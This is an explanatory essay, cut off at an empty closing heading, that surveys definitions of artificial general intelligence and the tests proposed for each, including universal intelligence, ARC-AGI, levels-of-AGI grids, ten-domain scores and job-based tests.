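# Defining artificial general intelligence, and judging AI models by their fitness for products

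## What people have meant by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, at a roughly human level, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. The short survey of definitions *AGI*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build such a system. Fortune (2026) put the combined market value of the leading companies pursuing this goal at more than $1 trillion, and called the term AGI "stubbornly amorphous".

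### Narrow AI and the wish for something broader

For most of the field's history, a working AI system did one job. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives reading zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam as typical examples. A famous example is Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play draughts or read a letter. Researchers call such systems narrow AI.

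The founders of the field had hoped for machines with a wide range of abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes one of them, Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that by the late 1990s some researchers felt their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, such as games, and had lost sight of that original aim. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who recalls that anyone who talked about "building real thinking machines" at the time was considered "a nutcase".

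The name AGI began as a book title. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters on powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". That title was likely to offend researchers working on narrower AI, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives two reasons for not using the existing phrase "strong AI". It implied that other AI was "weak", which seemed insulting to the developers of a program as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the g factor, the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

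(The dates are a little uncertain. Goertzel remembers 2002 for the email and 2005 for the book. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, give 2001 and 2007. Mark Gubrud had in any case used the same three words in a 1997 article on military technology, which neither man knew about.)

In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel said that a main goal of promoting AGI as a field was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. Almost from the start, the term did help people raise money. He also wanted to be among researchers who shared his ambitions. At the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, he realised that many AI researchers had similar ambitions, and even research projects, but kept them quiet for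 fear of their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. The organisers took no position on how to build AGI, because Goertzel wanted to keep the goal separate from any one approach.

Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI research when the term "artificial general intelligence" came into use. She described it to Scientific American as "a pejorative". In her view, it divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those wasting their time, although some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as research on games, later helped the whole field.

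### From thinking machines to paid work

The early definitions described something like a mind. Gubrud wrote of systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Pennachin and Goertzel, in a passage Toner quotes, imagined a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions".

There is no agreed way to test whether a machine has worries. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels of AGI, raises this problem about consciousness and argues that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The description that Legg and Goertzel popularised among computer scientists, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, fits this rule.

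The word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks. Minsky's machine greased cars, and a well-known test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at such tasks. Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is the observation that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell told Scientific American that as this difficulty became clear, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing to computer work that has economic value.

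People still use the older senses alongside the newer ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that some people who talk about AGI are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. The economic sense is not entirely new, since Gubrud's 1997 definition included usefulness in industrial and military operations.

### The OpenAI charter

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition matters because the company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

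"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step. OpenAI did not explain the words further. On a natural reading, a program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct would not qualify, but one that takes the client's instructions and completes the work itself would. Two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, gave the same definition in *The OpenAI Mission*, but with "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". Taken literally, "automated" is a much weaker requirement, because it includes machines that only repeat a fixed routine, such as a car wash.

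OpenAI's charter requires AGI to "outperform humans", while many other definitions require it only to match them. OpenAI did not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. On their scale, the charter's threshold best fits the "Exceptional" level, which starts at the 99th percentile of those adults. They think many other definitions, including Legg's, best fit the "Competent" level, which starts at the 50th percentile. Someone using OpenAI's definition and someone using Legg's could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

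OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" defines AGI by reference to the labour market, which is appealing because wages and prices already exist. Much paid work is physical, however, and OpenAI did not specify whether that counts. Morris and colleagues take the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not. They point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. They also distinguish being able to do a job from actually doing it, and would still want to call a capable system AGI if law or custom kept it out of work and nobody saw its economic value.

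OpenAI's wording varies. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission without defining AGI and writes of putting "truly general AI" in people's hands. Others have taken the economic idea further and dropped abilities from the definition. METR lists two such definitions, one based on $100 billion in profits and the other on 10% growth in the world economy.

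### Breadth, level and superintelligence

Part of the confusion comes from not separating how many things a system can do from how well it does them. Musser shows that generality, the range of tasks a system can do or learn, is independent of its level of ability. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, would attempt almost any request a user could put into words, though they handled most requests badly.

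Morris and colleagues built their scale on the same two dimensions. They do not count calculator software as AI, and their examples of superhuman narrow AI include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the chess engine Stockfish. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT as general but put it at the lowest level for AI, "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. They judged the language models of the day competent at short essays and simple code, and weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. The ratings are long out of date, but the distinction between the two dimensions still holds.

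People disagree about how well a system must perform across a wide range of tasks to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality was the key property and that language models already had it, so AGI had arrived. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough across that range to count.

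Breadth comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues used two categories, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. When he explained the name, Goertzel had conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

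Superintelligence means ability far above the human level across nearly all tasks. The idea is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Gizmodo reprints. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, defines an AGI as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, where a large group means tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AlphaFold and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

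In ordinary talk, people have come to blur the two ideas. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean what he would call ASI. The threshold in OpenAI's charter falls between the two, above the median human and well below Genewein and colleagues' army of experts. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model might be AGI, or close to it, listeners needed to know which threshold the company meant.

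### Models, harnesses, products and benchmarks

It also matters what is being called intelligent, because "an AI" usually means a model together with a good deal of other software. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes a language model as something that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it responds to one prompt and stops, and it has no memory from one call to the next. A model can produce a request to search the web or run a program, but other software has to carry it out.

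That other software, called the harness, consists of the instructions, the tools, the memory, and the loop that calls the model repeatedly until the job is finished. Some engineers reserve the word "scaffold" for parts of this, but it is simpler to use "harness" for everything except the model. A model and its harness form an agent, a system that can act as well as reply.

The product is what a customer buys. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are products for programmers, each with a harness and a model inside it. Hugging Face points out that two products with the same model can feel completely different because their makers designed the harness differently. Putting a better model in the same harness also changes the experience. A product also comes with a price, a certain speed and sometimes customer support.

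A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real issues from popular Python projects. An agent passes a task only if its changes fix the failing tests without breaking any that were working. Scores on this benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. A scoring rule should not rely on an agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

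As Anthropic notes, anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. This complicates claims about AGI. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and a score for the bare model would not reflect how the system performs in use. They acknowledge that this makes the same model look more intelligent in a better harness. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches.

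Burnell and colleagues want to track progress toward AGI with tests of ten mental faculties, including learning, reasoning and social cognition. They add that these tests don't replace trying a system on the actual work before putting it to use. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. He told Science News that current models are useful in many ways and said, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent".

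Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether any version of AGI is definite enough for a laboratory to work towards or an investor to fund. The second is whether product fitness would be a better target, where product fitness means that a model, in its harness, does a particular product's job well, cheaply and reliably enough to be worth using. Answering "no" to the first would not settle the second, because a precise target can still be the wrong one.

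## Rival definitions and how each is measured

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do certain tasks or must be able to learn new ones. The same model can therefore score well under one definition and badly under another. The most exact definition is not usable as a test, because nobody can compute the score it defines.

### Doing tasks or learning them

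This disagreement is older than the term AGI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces it to two founders of the field. In 1968 Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person. John McCarthy put more weight on tasks a machine had never seen and nobody had prepared it for.

The difference between having a skill and being able to learn new ones hardly matters when judging people. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not good evidence of that ability, because it may come entirely from the programmers.

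Some definitions explicitly require the ability to learn. Murray Shanahan's definition, one of nine that Morris and colleagues review, requires a system that is not specialised but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers only how a system performs at work, so a system with every skill built in would satisfy it.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ in which tasks they count. The broadest includes every problem that a computer could pose. Some narrower definitions cover the mental abilities that psychologists test in people, and others cover the jobs that employers pay for.

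### Every environment a computer could simulate

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from experts and reduced them to an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula:

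$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *π* (pi) is the agent, the system being measured, and *μ* (mu) is an environment, such as a game. The environment gives the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and Σ means adding up the results over the whole set. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

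The remaining term, 2 to the power of minus *K*(*μ*), is the weight given to each environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

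Some such weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with a typical IQ question, in which the test-taker must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler, and an agent that reasons this way will tend to do well on Υ.

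The formula ranks familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue has a very high *V* in chess, but chess is only one environment, and its complexity gives it a tiny weight. Deep Blue scores close to nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but its universal intelligence is higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

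Nobody can calculate the exact number, however, because nobody can calculate *K*. To prove that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Finding shorter programs improves the estimate of *K*, but doesn't show how close it is to the true value. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and offer an approximation.

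An approximation brings back some of the arbitrariness that the formula was meant to remove. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But *K* is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Two testers who chose different languages could therefore rank the same agents differently.

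Simplicity is also a disputed basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence is linked to making good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more practical worry is that the simplest environments count most, and few of them would resemble tasks people want done.

### Learning efficiency

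François Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thought that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

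$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

*T* is a task from a chosen range, and "Avg" means the average over that range. For each task, *θ* (theta) is the skill level that counts as solving it, and *ω* (omega) is how much we value solving it. *C* is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback the system learns from. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, each weighted by its probability, *P* with the subscript *C*.

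The fraction at the end contains the main idea. *P* is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and *E* is the relevant new information it receives during training. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far the system must go beyond its training. If two systems learn the same task equally well and face the same generalisation difficulty, but one needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system scores half as much on the task.

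Chollet gives a small example of generalisation difficulty. A program learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so relying on Occam's razor alone gives the wrong answer. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. In Chollet's view, a task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that fits past data also works on new cases, and success on such a task is no evidence of intelligence.

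Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be computed exactly, because he defines *GD*, *P* and *E* by the lengths of shortest programs. The result also depends on which tasks one includes and how much one values them, so it isn't a single number for all purposes. Chollet acknowledges this. He thinks all intelligence is relative to some range of tasks, and that for human-like AI the range should be a human one.

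### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or keeping only the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then sees a new grid and must draw the correct result, including working out its size. Chollet allowed three attempts, and an attempt failed if any square was wrong.

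Since he could not measure prior knowledge and experience, Chollet tried to hold them constant. The puzzles contain no words or real-world pictures. They rely only on knowledge that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people may have from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how small numbers and basic shapes work. Every puzzle is different, and he kept 200 of the 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them. Three people with high IQs could solve all the puzzles between them, though not all three could do so individually.

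Chollet himself listed weaknesses in ARC. Nobody had shown that success on it predicted success at anything else. He had not measured how much generalisation each puzzle required, and a program might be able to solve the puzzles through some unintelligent shortcut.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), developers can take a shortcut by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The private puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code correctly, even though the prompt did not mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for.

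By September 2026, models had nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (2026) uses that first version to test whether a system that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule in closely related cases. Accuracy scores also leave out cost, which is a serious omission for a test of efficiency. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

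ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures efficiency directly in one sense, by comparing how many actions a player takes with how many a person new to the game takes. It consists of 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them private, and players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. (Legg and Hutter had noted that animals being tested likewise have to work out what the experimenter wants.) For each completed level, the scorer divides the human number of actions by the player's number and squares the result, so a model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

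Suppose a model completes the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as a person on each, and gets stuck on the fourth. Those three levels carry 6/15 of the total weight. The model gets a quarter of that, so it scores 10% for the game, compared with 40% if it had matched human efficiency.

Ten members of the public try each game, and a game qualifies if at least two of them finish it. The human standard for a level comes from a player slightly better than typical among those who completed it. The foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that most people could solve any given one, although six or more of the ten solved many of them.

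The action count also leaves out the reasoning a model does between moves, which can be long and expensive, and everything it learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how efficiently a system explores something new. That is an important part of Chollet's definition, but his formula also includes prior knowledge, which the test doesn't account for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that tests of this sort may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

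The harness can greatly change a model's score. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% in a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation excludes purpose-built harnesses from its official leaderboard on the grounds that the scores reflect the skill of the harness designers.

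At release no leading model reached 1% under those conditions. Progress since then has been very fast.

### A grid of levels

The ARC tests measure one ability in depth, whereas Morris and colleagues tried to place every AI system on one grid, with performance down the side and generality along the top. They filled it in as follows in September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
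|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
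| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with skilled adults, so one that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To be placed in the last column, a system must reach the required level on most cognitive tasks, including what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The definition is mainly about doing tasks, but learning is one of them. Physical ability makes a system more general but is not required.

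Morris and colleagues wanted to use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than a standard benchmark. The framework's main weakness is that they did not supply a list of such tasks, and they describe their own placings as approximate until a standard set exists. They considered one existing list, five challenges from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that include understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They thought that failing some of these might show that a system is not an AGI, but that it was unclear whether passing would show that it is.

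The word "most" is also a problem. Read literally, it would let a system qualify as Expert AGI if it reached the 90th percentile on 60% of cognitive tasks and could learn new skills, even if it were hopeless at the other 40%. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reserves its top grade of generality for systems that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks in all domains. This is stricter, but it makes the missing list of tasks even more important.

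It may be unfair to judge the grid as a test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) groups it with "deflationary" accounts of AGI, which are meant to give researchers a common language rather than reveal the true nature of intelligence. The grid works quite well as a common language because it lets people describe a system as expert but narrow, or general but unreliable, without first agreeing on where AGI begins.

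### Ten mental abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of psychological testing and divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. A system can earn up to ten percentage points in each of ten domains, and a score of 100% means AGI.

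| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

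Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, for instance, you might tell the system your shopping list and ask for it again another day. Both models scored zero on this domain, even though GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics. Both also scored zero for avoiding made-up facts, which is worth four of the ten points for memory retrieval.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally, but say that other weights could be reasonable. The choice strongly affects a model's score. Suppose someone cares most about what schools examine and gives 20% each to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, with the remaining 40% split equally among the other seven domains. GPT-5 earned 90%, 100% and 100% of the available marks in the first three domains, which is worth 58 points. It averaged 40% in the other seven, which is worth 16 points, so its total would be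 74%.

If the three kinds of memory get the 20% weights instead, GPT-5 scores 44%. It earned 40%, 0% and 40% in those domains, which contributes 16 points, and averaged 70% in the other seven, which contributes 28. The same answers therefore put GPT-5 either three-quarters of the way to AGI or less than halfway, depending on the weights. The measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also varies, from 20 points under the memory weights to 30 under the published weights and about 33 under the school weights.

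Whatever positive weights an average uses, strength in one domain can make up for total failure in another. Reynolds (2025), *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that earns nine points for speed although it cannot retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a plain average. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scores zero on memory storage, and so would hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total.

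Their method is also less fixed than a reader might expect from the precise percentages. They specify tasks and give examples, but do not provide a finished set of questions with an automatic scoring rule. Anyone can test a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is harder for a company to train on them, but two careful graders may reach different totals.

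Gary Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, describes his part in the work as tiny. He signed because he supports the effort to say what a flexible, general mind involves, and because he thinks definitions based on profits or jobs miss the point. iPhones, for example, have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. He did not agree with every detail, and said full agreement would be impractical with more than 30 authors. His main reservation is that the definition rests on benchmarks, which people can game. He also called some decisions, including the weights, "fairly arbitrary", and hoped that researchers would keep replacing the tests and not treat them as a permanent checklist.

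The published scores are still used, however. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, takes its machine scores from the 2025 table, although the models in that table are now well behind the best.

### Which humans, and which parts of the system

Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, has ten headings like the Hendrycks definition, but it produces a profile of ten separate scores, with no weights or total. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each mental faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, and the testers calculate what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

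The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This is a lower bar than that of Morris and colleagues, who compare systems with skilled adults. It also seems lower than the Hendrycks definition, where 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten domains. A system could beat the median person in the DeepMind sample on every faculty and still fall short of AGI on either of the other two scales.

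So far the framework is mostly a plan. The three profiles in the March 2026 paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and said they were working with academics to fill the gaps.

The two groups also disagree about harnesses. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, developers feed a model huge amounts of text at once because it cannot form lasting memories, or connect it to a search engine because it cannot reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system with its tools and count what it achieves.

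The better approach depends on what one wants to know. A researcher studying how a model works has good reason to separate the model's own memory from a file of notes, but someone who wants to know whether an assistant will remember a shopping list probably does not care where the list is stored.

### Jobs as the test

A third group of tests measures whether a machine can do people's jobs, rather than testing its mental faculties. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed one in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass his "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

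Nilsson's score, the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, is easy to understand and close to what many people mean by human-level AI. But it would rise just as fast if engineers built a thousand separate machines for a thousand jobs, and few people would call that collection a general intelligence. Nilsson saw this and argued for building general systems that people could teach to do any job, but such systems would not score higher than specialized machines that do the same jobs. The score also covers physical work, and somebody has to decide how to count jobs and what "acceptably" means in each. The list of jobs itself changes as machines take over parts of the work.

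Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" replaces the list of jobs with the single task of turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The task involves varied work, and the result would be easy to check. Morris and colleagues, who also review this test, worry that a system told to pursue only profit might do so in ways that nobody wants.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, proposes the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). It tests learning as well as work. The candidate is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The AI passes if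 it does the job as well as a skilled human.

Turing's original test required a machine to pass for a person in a text conversation. Ng notes that when the Loebner Prize competition ran the test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. His version rewards useful work instead. Keeping the job secret also prevents developers from tuning their models to it, as they do, at least indirectly, with any published set of questions. He would also be glad to see every system fail, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI mislead students and company directors and could feed an investment bubble.

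The test is weakest in generalizing from one job to all of them. Ng accepts as reasonable the definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but his test, as described, covers only what one judge chooses. A system that could learn 80% of all computer-based jobs would have an 80% chance of passing on a job picked at random. If it had to pass on ten such jobs, its chance would fall to about 11%. Ng does not say how many jobs or judges there should be. Each additional job or judge would add several days of work for the judge and for the human professionals who set the standard.

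### The definitions side by side

The last column of this table shows whether anyone can run the test as its designers describe it, which is separate from whether the definition is good.

| Definition | What it counts | What it ignores | Can anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Reward earned across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Whether people care about the tasks; the cost of computing | No, only approximations |
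| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Skill gained relative to prior knowledge and experience | Skill that comes from heavy preparation | Not the formula; ARC-AGI tests part of the idea |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Performance on most cognitive tasks, compared with skilled adults | Physical tasks; whether anyone uses the system | Not without an agreed list of tasks |
| A Definition of AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten mental abilities, with equal weights | Physical skills; economic value | Yes, by hand, though graders may differ |
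| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Ten mental faculties, each compared with a sample of adults | How the system works inside; any overall total | Not in full; several faculties lacked good tests in March 2026 |
| Employment test (Nilsson) | The fraction of human jobs that machines can do | Whether one system or many do them | Only in part, job by job |
| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | Learning and doing an undisclosed computer-based job | Physical work; jobs the judge does not choose | Yes, but slowly, and one pass covers one job |

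## Is the term too vague to be useful?

A word can have several definitions and still do its job. Chemists and cooks mean different things by "salt" and seldom confuse each other. The complaint about "AGI" is that its users do confuse each other, on matters of consequence. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use "AGI" for different things.
2. The differences change the verdict on real systems, so one model can be AGI by some definitions and not by others.
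3. No agreed test settles the matter.
4. Therefore no important decision, such as whether to release a model or pay a business partner, should depend on whether a system is AGI.

The range of definitions above strongly supports the first premise. OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 is a good test of the other two.

The argument that "AGI" is too vague to be useful applies only when the term is used without a definition, as it was in the most prominent claims about Astra. Two companies can write their own definition into a contract and appoint someone to judge whether it has been met, whatever others mean by the term.

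### Vague, ambiguous or contested

Critics usually call the term vague, but they have three separate problems in mind.

A word is vague if its borders are unclear. "Tall" is about height, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bank" does. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the phrase "essentially contested" for words that people disagree about how to apply because they disagree about what is valuable. "Fair" is an example, since two people can know exactly what a tax does and understand each other, but still argue about whether the tax is fair.

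A vague word needs a cutoff, even an arbitrary one. Many countries, for example, treat people as adults from the age of 18, although people mature gradually. If a word is ambiguous, speakers only have to say which meaning they intend. Neither remedy ends a dispute over a contested word, because the dispute is about which meaning to choose.

Whether "AGI" is vague or means different things to different people also matters because AI keeps improving. If the term were only vague, progress would eventually end the argument, just as everyone agrees that a seven-foot person is tall. If people mean different things by it, a model could improve enormously in one respect and still leave some of them unconvinced.

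### One model, several verdicts

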